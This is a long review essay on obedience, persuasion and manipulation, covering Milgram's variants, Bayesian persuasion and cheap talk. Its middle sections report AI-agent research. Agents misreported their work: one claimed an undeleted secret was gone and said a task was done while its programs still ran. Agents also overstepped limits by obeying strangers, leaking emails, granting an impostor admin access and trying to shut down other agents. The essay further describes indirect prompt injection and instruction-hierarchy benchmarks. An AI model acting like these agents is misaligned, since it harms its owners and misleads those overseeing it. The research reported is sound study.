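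Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results of all 23 versions, only 18 of which appeared in Milgram's book. In the standard version, 25 of 40 people reached 450 volts. (The familiar figure of 65% is 26 out of 40, the result in three other versions.)

| Version | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Participant chooses the shock level, without orders | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
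| Experimenter leaves the room and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Another apparent volunteer has authority to set the level | 11 of 20 | 55% |
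| Another apparent volunteer only suggests the level | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Somebody else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |

In the version without orders, one person in 40 chose to go to 450 volts, so the experimenter's orders raised the rate by 60 percentage points. Haslam and colleagues estimated the separate effects of 14 features of the experiments and found that the absence of explicit orders had the largest effect.

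Obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left the room, although the same scientist gave the orders. This may be because it is easier to defy someone who isn't there. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis that divides Milgram's versions by whether stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter. On average, 55% of people completed the versions where it did, and 11% completed the versions where it did not. The two rebellious colleagues probably made defiance easier too. They had a much larger effect than the two who urged the participant on, whose effect fell just short of statistical significance.

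The evidence about standing is harder to interpret. Moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport made no significant difference to obedience. After allowing for the other features, Haslam and colleagues found more obedience to a peer than to a scientist, though they suspect this result is unreliable because it comes from only two versions with a peer, with 20 people in each. The peer had authority to set the level in one version and only suggested levels in the other, where far fewer people obeyed. Haslam and colleagues attribute the low obedience to the lack of clear orders, but the peer also lacked authority in that version, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

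Two versions left out of that analysis provide better evidence that standing matters. In one, the experimenter told participants to stop while the learner urged them to continue. In the other, the experimenter and the learner swapped roles. All 20 participants in each version stopped before 450 volts, so the learner's wish to continue did not have the force of the experimenter's orders. But people needed much less pressure to stop hurting someone than to continue.

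### What the participants were obeying

Milgram explained obedience by proposing that people under authority can enter an "agentic state", in which they carry out another person's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* points out that this can't explain why other people in the same situation refused. Milgram's own participants also provide some evidence against it. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, those who obeyed fully gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski still defend the theory, because people may have felt less responsible at the time than they did looking back.

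The first three prods were requests or suggestions, and they generally worked. Only the fourth, which told participants that they had no choice, was unmistakably an order, and participants always refused it. Critics conclude that participants weren't following orders at all. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from someone in authority can work as a command, and that the fourth prod contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. Raz's account fits this reply well, since the experimenter had authority over the procedure but not over whether people stayed.

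According to the leading rival theory, "engaged followership", people will do bad things if they think doing so serves a worthy cause, which in this case was science (Jarrett, 2017, *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not*). If so, the experimenter succeeded more by persuasion than by command. But Grzyb and Dolinski cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test.

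Some participants may not have believed the shocks were real. In recordings of 91 conversations held straight after the sessions, most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner wasn't really being harmed, though they had an obvious motive to say so (PsyPost, 2019). The experimenter also often went beyond the four scripted prods when pressing people to continue. *Manufacturing Pessimism* accepts that the experiments show the influence of a situation, but argues that Milgram reported them selectively to support a bleak story about human nature.

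Nobody could ethically repeat the full procedure today. Jerry Burger devised a shortened version that ends at the tenth of the 30 switches, or 150 volts, and Grzyb and Dolinski used it in Poland. All ten switches were pressed by 36 of 40 people, and by 31 of 40 in a group who had first taught the learner the material. The difference was not significant, but the experimenter had to prod the second group significantly more often. We can't compare these rates directly with Milgram's 62.5%, because some people who reached 150 volts would presumably have stopped later.

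*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* avoids the problem of disbelief by dropping the cover story. Participants receive orders to give another person electric shocks that they know are real. Because the shocks are real, the experimenters can't order anything that would cause serious injury, so the studies provide less evidence about orders that seem dangerous.

### An order fixes only part of the act

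Milgram's participants were supposed to run a memory test as well as press the switches. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked how closely people followed the whole procedure in 136 recorded sessions. Robbins's *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* says these sessions came from the four versions closest to the standard one. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the participants who seemed to obey broke the study's rules most of the time. Others followed the experimenter's instructions while working against their purpose. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* notes that many tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers or saying them more loudly.

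No instruction settles every detail of an action. "Book Monday at ten" leaves open how long the meeting will last, which room to use and what B should do if that time is already taken. If making the booking involves 200 yes-or-no choices and A's message settles 20 of them, B has to settle the other 180. A can write a longer message, but can't foresee every circumstance, and B will have to interpret the extra sentences too.

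A therefore depends on B's goals as well as its obedience. If B wants the meeting to be useful, it will probably move a routine reminder to make room, but not a funeral. If B only wants to clear its list of requests, it might delete both. Workers exploit the same dependence when they "work to rule" in protest, doing exactly what the rules require and nothing more. This can bring a business to a standstill without anyone disobeying an order.

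In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues told an AI agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept answering emails it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers spent several days refining the instruction and eventually restricted the agent to unread messages. Another agent, Ash, was asked to monitor a file. It started two background programs that would have run forever, and reported that the job was done.

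How much of an action people specify also affects whether they see the result as their own doing. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments on this. When people act deliberately, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Psychologists use this illusion to measure the feeling of agency, the immediate sense of having made something happen.

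In the first experiment, 35 people pressed a key that caused a beep. The computer then spoke a direction and a square moved that way. People underestimated the time between the key press and the beep, but overestimated the time between the spoken direction and the movement. In the second experiment, 47 people played a game in which a character gained or lost points by moving left or right. Players either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar to leave it to chance, and the computer announced the direction before the character moved. They underestimated the time before the computer spoke by about 42 milliseconds, after an adjustment for the length of the interval, but there was no such effect for the time before the character moved. This was true whichever key they used.

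Didion and colleagues also asked the players whether they had caused the movement. Players generally said yes if they had used an arrow key and no if they had used the space bar. These judgements were accurate, since only the arrow keys let them control the direction. Their feeling of agency was less accurate, because it didn't extend past the computer's response even when the player had chosen the outcome. Didion and colleagues suggest designing systems that make people stop and consider their responsibility. They also caution that the game was very simple, so people might react differently to an assistant whose mistakes have serious consequences.

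### Ranking instructions by source

An AI agent built on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, may receive instructions from several sources at once, so developers train models to rank instructions by source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the usual order, from highest to lowest, as the system prompt, the user, the conversation so far and the output of tools. The system prompt is text that the model's deployer uses to set its general behaviour, and tool outputs include any web pages and emails the model retrieves. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. For each of the ten possible pairs of these levels, the model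 should follow both instructions if they are compatible and the higher-ranking one if they conflict.

The ranking gives instructions something like Hart's content-independent authority, in that a system prompt outranks a user's message because of its source. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the ranking is meant to keep the model under its deployers' control, even when users or outside material would lead it to act otherwise.

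The model also has to recognise what counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* gives the example of an email that is only information in one context but, with the same wording, implies a request to share project details in another. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material that the model should treat as information, and the model follows it.

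*IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI-security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 configurations of language models on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user's request over tool outputs 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. When nothing conflicted, the models succeeded more than 96% of the time, so their main difficulty was deciding which instruction to follow rather than understanding instructions or carrying them out.

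Results varied widely around these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in a tool output, while Qwen 3 235B-A22B resisted only 5.4%. Grok 4.20 upheld the system prompt 92.7% of the time but the user's request only 61.2%. Models were better at protecting private information from planted instructions (80.3%) than at keeping the language and format of their answers (49.8%). The controller's wording also affected compliance. When models were asked directly to break a rule, McCauley and colleagues raised average compliance with the rule from 78.3% to 93.2% by strengthening the system prompt, for instance by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it.

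A model can comply with the system prompt without giving it any special authority, if it would have done the same thing anyway. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) checks for this by putting both of the conflicting instructions in the user's message, where neither outranks the other, to get a baseline for how often the model picks each one on its content alone. Compared with this baseline, three of the eight models followed an instruction more often when it came from the system prompt, two showed no effect, and three followed it less often. The differences ranged from +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B to −0.29 for one of the two Llama models.

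*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that compliance also varies with the language of the instructions. Developers can't simply rely on other models to check compliance. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that AI judges often preferred answers that followed the user and broke the system prompt. On a set of examples with frequent conflicts, most of the judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Training a model on such judgements might teach it to rank the user above the system prompt.

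### When strangers give the orders

The ranking works only if the system can tell who is speaking. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks looking for weaknesses in a group of agents with email accounts, chat, memory and control of their own computers. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner. Shapira's team wanted to find out which failures were possible and didn't estimate how common they were. They also let strangers talk to the agents directly, which the software's security advice recommended against.

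The agents carried out most non-owners' requests unless they looked openly suspicious. Two of them, Doug and Mira, ran commands and transferred files for a non-owner without involving their owner. Ash handed over records of 124 emails, and later the contents of nine that had nothing to do with the person asking. Jarvis refused a request for a Social Security number alone but disclosed the number as part of a complete email.

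Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the model that resisted every planted instruction in the benchmark. The two results are compatible because the benchmark's planted instructions arrived in tool outputs, which the model should treat as information, whereas non-owners spoke to the agents directly in chat. A ranking that puts users above tools doesn't help an agent tell its owner from a stranger when both can message it.

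When Ash obeyed strangers, it also failed at the later stages of an instruction. After a non-owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret, Ash wiped its local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox. Ash also agreed to leave a chat server when a non-owner demanded it, although only an administrator could remove Ash. Its owner then told it that the server was Ash's own, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

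The agents refused some orders. One rejected more than 14 variations on a false claim to special authority, and Ash would not forge the sender of an email. But a refusal was not always final. One non-owner got Ash to adopt rules that the non-owner could keep editing. Ash refused to act on the new rules about half the time, but always complied after the non-owner revised them. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server.

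Ash caught a non-owner posing as its owner in a channel where the two had already been talking, because the account's permanent ID hadn't changed. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the same impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. Doug and Mira received an email whose author claimed to be their real owner and said that someone had stolen the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, then checked it by messaging the owner's chat account for confirmation, which a thief in control of that account could also have given.

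## Persuasion: steering a rational target by choosing what it learns

Even if B takes orders only from its own employer, A can tell B that the large meeting room is free on Monday, and B may book Monday for that reason. Kamenica (2019) uses the word "persuasion" only for this kind of influence, through information, and not for changing the target's incentives (by payments or threats, for example) or making an action easier to carry out.

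A controller can steer a target that reasons perfectly a long way without telling it anything false. In the formal models that Little (2023) surveys, such a target can't be fooled, because it understands the controller's strategy and allows for the controller's motives. It revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how likely it made the evidence, and then takes the best action given those beliefs.

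### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both mistakes equally bad. She therefore convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (The model assumes that she convicts at exactly 0.5, where she is indifferent.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows which investigation he chose.

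Suppose there are 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits all of them, because each is probably innocent. If he runs an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones, so 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get the same result. The judge knows this, so when she sees "guilty", she puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, and she convicts all 60.

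The judge has made no reasoning error, and convicting is a correct response to each "guilty" result. But half the people she convicts are innocent, and only 70 of her 100 verdicts are right. She would have got the same number right by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

The baseline is zero convictions and the best possible rate is 60%, so the judge's susceptibility to convicting is 0.6. A prosecutor who just uncovered the truth would get a conviction rate of 30%, half the maximum, so his skill would be 0.5. The prosecutor has more control over acquittals than convictions, because he can always get an acquittal by investigating nothing but can get a conviction at most 60% of the time.

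Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this investigation are typical of the best ones. First, when the target takes the action the controller likes least, the target is certain that this action is right. The judge never acquits a guilty person, because the prosecutor would do better to move that person into the "guilty" group, making it both larger and more convincing. Second, when the target does what the controller wants, the target is barely willing to do it. Evidence that left the judge 80% sure would be stronger than the prosecutor needs. A car dealer can use the same method by frankly telling some customers that a model isn't for them, which makes the remaining customers confident enough to buy.

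The prosecutor could also replace his report with a recommendation to convict or acquit, and the judge would follow it every time. She would do so because of the information it carries, even though it looks like an instruction. If he recommended convicting 70 people, only 43% of them would be guilty, and she would ignore him.

### Why the ceiling is 60%

A rational target's beliefs must average to its prior, the probability it started with. If the judge expected the investigation to leave her more confident of guilt on average, she should have been more confident already. In the example, she ends up at 0.5 in 60 cases and at 0 in the other 40, and

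$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality imposes no other restriction. Any set of beliefs that averages to the prior could result from some investigation.

The ceiling follows from this. Let μ₀ be the prior, t the threshold at which the judge convicts, and q the share of defendants she convicts. Her belief is at least t in each case where she convicts, and it can't be below zero in the others, so

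$\mu_0 \ge q \times t + (1-q) \times 0, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad q \le \dfrac{\mu_0}{t}$

With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, this is 60%. (If the prior is already above the threshold, she convicts everyone without any persuasion.) Applying the formula to stricter judges gives these figures for 100 defendants:

| Judge's threshold | Most convictions possible | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
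|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

A threshold of 0.9 suits a judge who thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. It cuts the maximum conviction rate to one third. A stricter standard of proof therefore makes the target harder to persuade, but only by preventing convictions of innocent people. Even the strictest judge will convict the 30 guilty defendants if the prosecutor proves their guilt.

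Even a judge who considers both mistakes equally bad would gain by announcing a threshold of 0.9, since the prosecutor would have to bring her better evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if she could bind herself to acquit unless she was certain, she could force him to reveal everything. But such a commitment is hard to keep to, because she would want to convict a defendant who was 60% likely to be guilty, and a prosecutor who expected her to give in would supply no stronger evidence than that.

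Kamenica and Gentzkow solve other problems by plotting the controller's payoff against the target's belief. They then draw the graph's concave closure, the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. Its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the controller can get. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the closure climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. The controller does best to reveal nothing if its payoff graph never bends upwards, and everything if the graph always does.

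In one of their applications, a lobbyist can fund a study for a politician, who sets a policy, such as a tax rate, at the level she expects to be best for society. The lobbyist's preferred level is a weighted average of society's best level and a fixed, more extreme one. If society's best level has more than half the weight, he should fund a study that reveals everything, and if it has less than half, he should fund nothing. How extreme the fixed level is makes no difference. Because the politician's beliefs average to her prior, he can't change the average policy, only how closely the policy follows the facts. He doesn't want a slanted study in either case. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if industries do gain from slanted research, either its audience isn't fully rational, the funders can distort the results afterwards, or the payoffs differ from this simple case.

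### What the prosecutor gains by being unable to lie

The prosecutor's success depends on commitment. He chooses how he will gather and report evidence before he knows what it will show, and he can't change the report later. If he could, and the judge couldn't check, he would report "guilty" in all 100 cases, even when a test came back "innocent". She would then learn nothing from the report, so her belief would stay at 0.3 and she would acquit everyone, reducing his conviction rate from 60% to zero.

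Some real controllers can make such a commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register trials before enrolling anyone, and a company that holds a public taste test can't easily hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the prosecutor can conceal results without changing the outcome, as long as he can't forge them and the judge knows which investigation he ran, because she can assume that any result he withholds was bad for his case.

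A prosecutor who already knows who is guilty is in a weaker position. Suppose he can prove guilt where it exists and can otherwise stay silent. The judge will treat silence as a sign of innocence, so the prosecutor will get only the 30 convictions for which he can prove guilt. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on communication into two groups. In the first, as here, a controller can withhold information but not lie. In the second, nobody can verify what the controller says. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no rules for communicating with a rational judge would let the prosecutor do better than he does with full commitment, so even a prosecutor who can lie cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted.

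### Cheap talk

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a controller can convey through such messages when its interests differ somewhat from the target's.

Suppose A knows how long a meeting needs to be, and any length from 0 to 60 minutes is equally likely. B books the time and wants the booking to match the need. A always wants three minutes more than the need. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the booking and what it wants. If B believed A's exact figures, A would add three minutes to each. B would then learn to subtract three, and A would start adding six. They can't keep up an exact code, but they can keep up a rough one:

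| Time the meeting needs | What B books on hearing which range it is in |
|---|---|
| Less than 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 8 to 28 minutes | 18 minutes |
| More than 28 minutes | 44 minutes |

B books the middle of whichever range A reports. If the meeting needs 8 minutes, A would like 11. Bookings of 4 and 18 minutes are both 7 minutes away from that, so A gains nothing by naming the wrong range. If the meeting needs 7 minutes, A would like 10, which is closer to 4 than to 18, so A truthfully reports the lowest range. At the other boundary, 28 minutes, A would like 31, which is 13 minutes from both 18 and 44.

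The general rule comes from this indifference at the boundaries. Let b be A's bias as a fraction of the whole range, which here is 3/60 or 1/20. At each boundary, the point b above it must lie halfway between the two neighbouring bookings, and this makes each interval longer than the one below by 4b. In the example, the intervals are 8, 20 and 32 minutes long. If there are N intervals and the first has length x, their lengths add up to

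$Nx + 2N(N-1)b = 1$

Since x must be positive, N intervals are possible only if

$2N(N-1)b < 1$

For b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so A can use at most three, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15 of the range. If A wanted 15 extra minutes or more, even two intervals would be impossible, and B would learn nothing from A's messages.

The rule gives a maximum, which A and B may not reach. They could settle on two ranges divided at 24 minutes, or B could ignore A and always book 30 minutes, in which case A would have no reason to send anything meaningful. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such interval solutions exist and gives a correct proof of the theorem.

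A's bias doesn't get it more time on average. B's bookings average 30 minutes with either three messages or none, because B books what it expects the meeting to need, and those expectations average to its prior mean. The bias only makes the bookings less accurate. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 7.6 minutes with three messages and would be zero with exact reports. If A could commit in advance, as the prosecutor can, it would do best to report the exact need. A naive B that booked whatever A asked for would also do better than the rational B, because it would always book only three minutes too many.

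*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that in this kind of problem, a small chance of garbled messages can also leave the parties better off, for almost every size of bias. The paper traces the idea to an example by Roger Myerson in which one player sends the other a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in just one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation they are in, but if it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. If the pigeon always arrived when sent, its absence would reveal the second situation, and the sender might release it in that situation too, to mislead the receiver.

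### Other sources and rival controllers

So far, the prosecutor has controlled everything the judge learns. Suppose the judge also hears an independent witness who is right 80% of the time, whatever the prosecutor does. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still applies, but the payoff to plot is now the chance that the judge convicts after hearing both the prosecutor's evidence and the witness.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the witness names 24 of the 30 guilty defendants and 14 of the 70 innocent ones. About 63% of these 38 people are guilty, so the judge convicts them, and the baseline is 38 convictions instead of zero. The prosecutor's old investigation now yields only 30 convictions. It shows that 40 defendants are innocent and leaves the other 60 with a probability of guilt of exactly 0.5, so the judge follows the witness, who clears 30 of them.

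The prosecutor's best new investigation sorts defendants into a large group who are 20% likely to be guilty and a small group who are 80% likely to be. The judge convicts everyone in the small group whatever the witness says, but convicts those in the large group only if the witness names them. This produces about 43 convictions, down from the 60 the prosecutor could get without the witness. The witness also raises the baseline from zero to 38 convictions, so the judge's susceptibility falls from 60 percentage points to about five.

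A rival can do more than an independent witness because it can respond to the first controller. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also commission any investigation, and the judge sees every result. The lawyer can take the prosecutor's 60 people at 0.5 and commission a test that proves a few of them guilty. This lowers the probability of guilt for the rest to just below 0.5, so the judge acquits them. The prosecutor could then commission another test to bring some of them back up to 0.5. One side can gain in this way whenever the judge is uncertain, so neither has a reason to stop until she knows the truth about every defendant and convicts only the 30 who are guilty.

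This argument requires the controllers to have opposed aims and access to the same facts. Two prosecutors who both wanted convictions would have no reason to expose each other's weak evidence. A lawyer who couldn't afford tests couldn't respond. The rival must also supply information. When a second controller shouted random directions in the left-right game, this reduced A's control without helping B choose.

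### Misjudged targets and imperfect reasoners

The best investigation leaves the judge exactly at her threshold, so it has no margin for error. If the prosecutor designs it for a threshold of 0.5 and her real threshold is 0.51, she acquits all 100 defendants. Aiming for 0.6 lowers his maximum to 50 convictions but works on any judge with a threshold up to 0.6. A sensible prosecutor therefore stays some distance from the limit, like Dennett's pilot. Robertson similarly concludes that the prosecutor can benefit even if the judge feels the loss from a wrongful conviction far more strongly than the gain from a just verdict, but only if he doesn't underestimate this aversion.

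A mistake about the prior hurts the controller just as much. If only 25% of defendants are guilty and the judge knows this, the investigation designed for 30% leaves her 44% sure of guilt after a "guilty" result, and again she acquits everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) analyses an inexperienced prosecutor who faces an experienced judge and doesn't know the prior. For problems with two possible states, such as guilt and innocence, it identifies the worst priors for the controller and the best signals against them.

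The judge may also be the one with the wrong prior. Suppose she believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor knows that 60% are. She still takes a "guilty" result to mean a 50% chance of guilt and convicts, but the original investigation now returns "guilty" for 77% of defendants. Her conviction rate exceeds 60%, which would be the maximum if her prior were right. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study controllers and targets who start from different beliefs. In their example, a politician designs an experiment to make a bureaucrat work harder on a policy. If the two share a prior, no experiment can raise the bureaucrat's average effort, so the politician can gain only when their priors differ.

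Errors in reasoning can make a judge easier or harder to steer than a rational one. A judge who treated every "guilty" result as proof, without asking how the investigation produced it, would convict all 100 defendants if the prosecutor arranged for everyone to get that result. A judge who dismissed everything the prosecutor told her would convict nobody. A rational judge can't lose on average by learning more, since she can always ignore the information. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its targets, limited rationality may be the reason.

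### Steering a crowd by blurring its information

People often learn from what others do as well as from what controllers tell them. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) model a planner and a long line of people who each decide in turn whether to take some action, such as buying a new car. The car is either good or bad, and neither the planner nor the buyers know which. Each buyer sees all the earlier buyers' decisions and receives a private signal, such as a tailored advert. The planner sets each signal's precision, which is the probability that it is right, but can't choose which way it points. The buyers know the precision.

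The buyers share a public belief, the probability that the car is good given the earlier decisions. If this belief is stronger than the next buyer's signal, she ignores her signal and follows the crowd. Her decision then reveals nothing to the people behind her, so the public belief stays the same and they copy her. Economists call this an information cascade.

A planner who wants to sell cars, whatever their quality, can exploit cascades. Suppose signals are normally right 80% of the time and the public belief that the car is good is 0.7. The next buyer will follow her signal, so there is a 62% chance that she buys. If the planner lowers the precision to just under 70%, she will buy even after a bad signal. Her purchase then reveals nothing about her signal, so the next buyer starts with the same belief of 0.7, and the planner can repeat this indefinitely. There is a 30% chance that the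 car is bad, and if it is, the buyers will never find out from one another.

Changing the precision in either direction costs the planner money, so Arghal and colleagues calculate when each change is worth it. When the public belief is only a little above one half, the planner keeps signals at their normal precision or improves them, because they are more likely than not to favour the car. When the belief is low enough that buyers are about to reject the car whatever their signals, the planner pays for better signals as a last resort. At a belief of 0.15, for example, nobody acts on a signal that is right 80% of the time, but raising the precision to 85% gives the planner about a one-in-four chance of a sale. The prosecutor facing a judge who acquits by default is in the same position, since more information can only help him. When the belief is very low, the planner stops paying for better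 signals.

An altruistic planner, who wants people to choose correctly, never gains by making signals less precise. It spends nothing when opinion is already strong. When opinion is near even odds, it pays for perfect signals if it can afford them. Between these cases, it may pay for just enough precision that each buyer acts on her signal, so that later buyers can learn from her choice.

Arghal and colleagues then simulated the car example with a language model, EXAONE Deep 32B. The model played the planner and the buyers, each with a personal profile, and also wrote adverts of whatever precision the planner requested. The simulated buyers reacted less than perfect reasoners would to signals that agreed with their beliefs and more to signals that contradicted them, so a cascade needed a stronger public belief to start.

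The simulated planner nevertheless chose precisions within 10% of the mathematical optimum for most public beliefs. When the car was bad and the planner wanted sales, both the simulated planner and the optimal planner facing perfect reasoners reduced buyers' welfare by 40 to 50% compared with no intervention. The optimal policy did less well with the simulated buyers because it was designed for buyers who reason perfectly.

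The simulated planner also cut its spending more gradually than the optimal policy as opinion grew stronger, and it kept trying even when beliefs were very low. Arghal and colleagues think it was adapting to buyers who overreact. That may be right, but some of the gradual spending might come from a known bias towards middling answers, which they use to explain why the planner avoided extreme precisions. The planner was also told what precision does and that it could go down as well as up, so it didn't have to discover blurring for itself. Since one model played every role, the buyers may have been unusually easy for the planner to predict. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human data, and their simulation doesn't measure how persuasive language models are with real customers.

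The simulation also departed from the theory in a way that affects whether it counts as persuasion. In the theory, nobody knows the car's quality, and an imprecise signal is wrong only by chance. But the model that wrote the adverts in the simulation knew whether the car was good. If asked for an imprecise advert for a bad car, it had to write something that might well give the buyer a false impression, which is close to deception.

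## Manipulation, deception and threats

Deception, such as a misleading advert, affects the information a target receives, while coercion affects the consequences of the target's choices. Manipulation is harder to classify. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places it among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, but philosophers still disagree about how it differs from each.

### Accounts of manipulation and three hard cases

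The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes Irving, who has tried and failed to give Tonya reasons to do what he wants. He might then charm her, nag her, exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement or let her know that he will sulk. People commonly call all of these manipulation, and a definition should identify what they have in common.

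It should also give sensible answers in harder cases. Suppose a mother who wants her son to visit truthfully tells him that she has been alone all month and that she once cancelled a holiday to nurse him. Or suppose a cigarette packet carries an accurate photograph of a diseased lung, which frightens smokers who already know the risks. Gorin describes a case of flattery in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*. Carlos, who has just had a poor performance review, tells his boss Lucinda that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes it, but he would have said it even if he didn't, because he only wants her to like him.

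On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Taken literally, this would cover a subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such adverts worked as well as people imagine. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning so completely. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum suggest a weaker version, in which manipulation is influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. That covers A putting Monday first in a list because B tends to choose the first option. It doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone every day, since the parent knows what the teenager is doing and why. Others count any non-rational influence as manipulation, but then the photograph of the lung and dressing smartly for an interview would both qualify.

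Hidden influence raises a further difficulty, because some of it is unavoidable. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon tells them that 90% of patients survive than that 10% die. The surgeon has to put it one way or the other, and some people conclude that choosing the wording deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, A has to list the days in some order, but it may still be manipulating B if it picks the order for its effect.

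A second account treats manipulation as trickery. In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters less. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. The account plausibly implies that the photograph isn't manipulative, because smokers have reason to be afraid. Whether the mother manipulates her son depends on how guilty he ought to feel. Even true statements can make him feel too guilty if they draw his attention to the cancelled holiday and away from his daily phone calls to her. Noggle's followers also disagree about whose norms count. If the mother sincerely but wrongly believes that her son should feel terrible, she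 is manipulating him by the correct norms but not by her own.

Carlos tricks Lucinda without telling her anything false about her work. She thinks he is praising her because the work was good, and his plan would fail if she knew his real motive. Gorin counts this as deception about intentions, but he also describes a case with no deception. A man is competing for a promotion with a coworker who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, making no secret that he wants her to relapse. She relapses, and he gets the promotion. She has no false beliefs about him or alcohol, so manipulation doesn't require deception. Noggle's broader account might still cover this case, if her desire to drink falls short of some norm for desires.

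According to a third account, manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King imagine a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. This account explains nagging and sulking well, but it can't explain Carlos's case, because he puts no pressure on Lucinda. Most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

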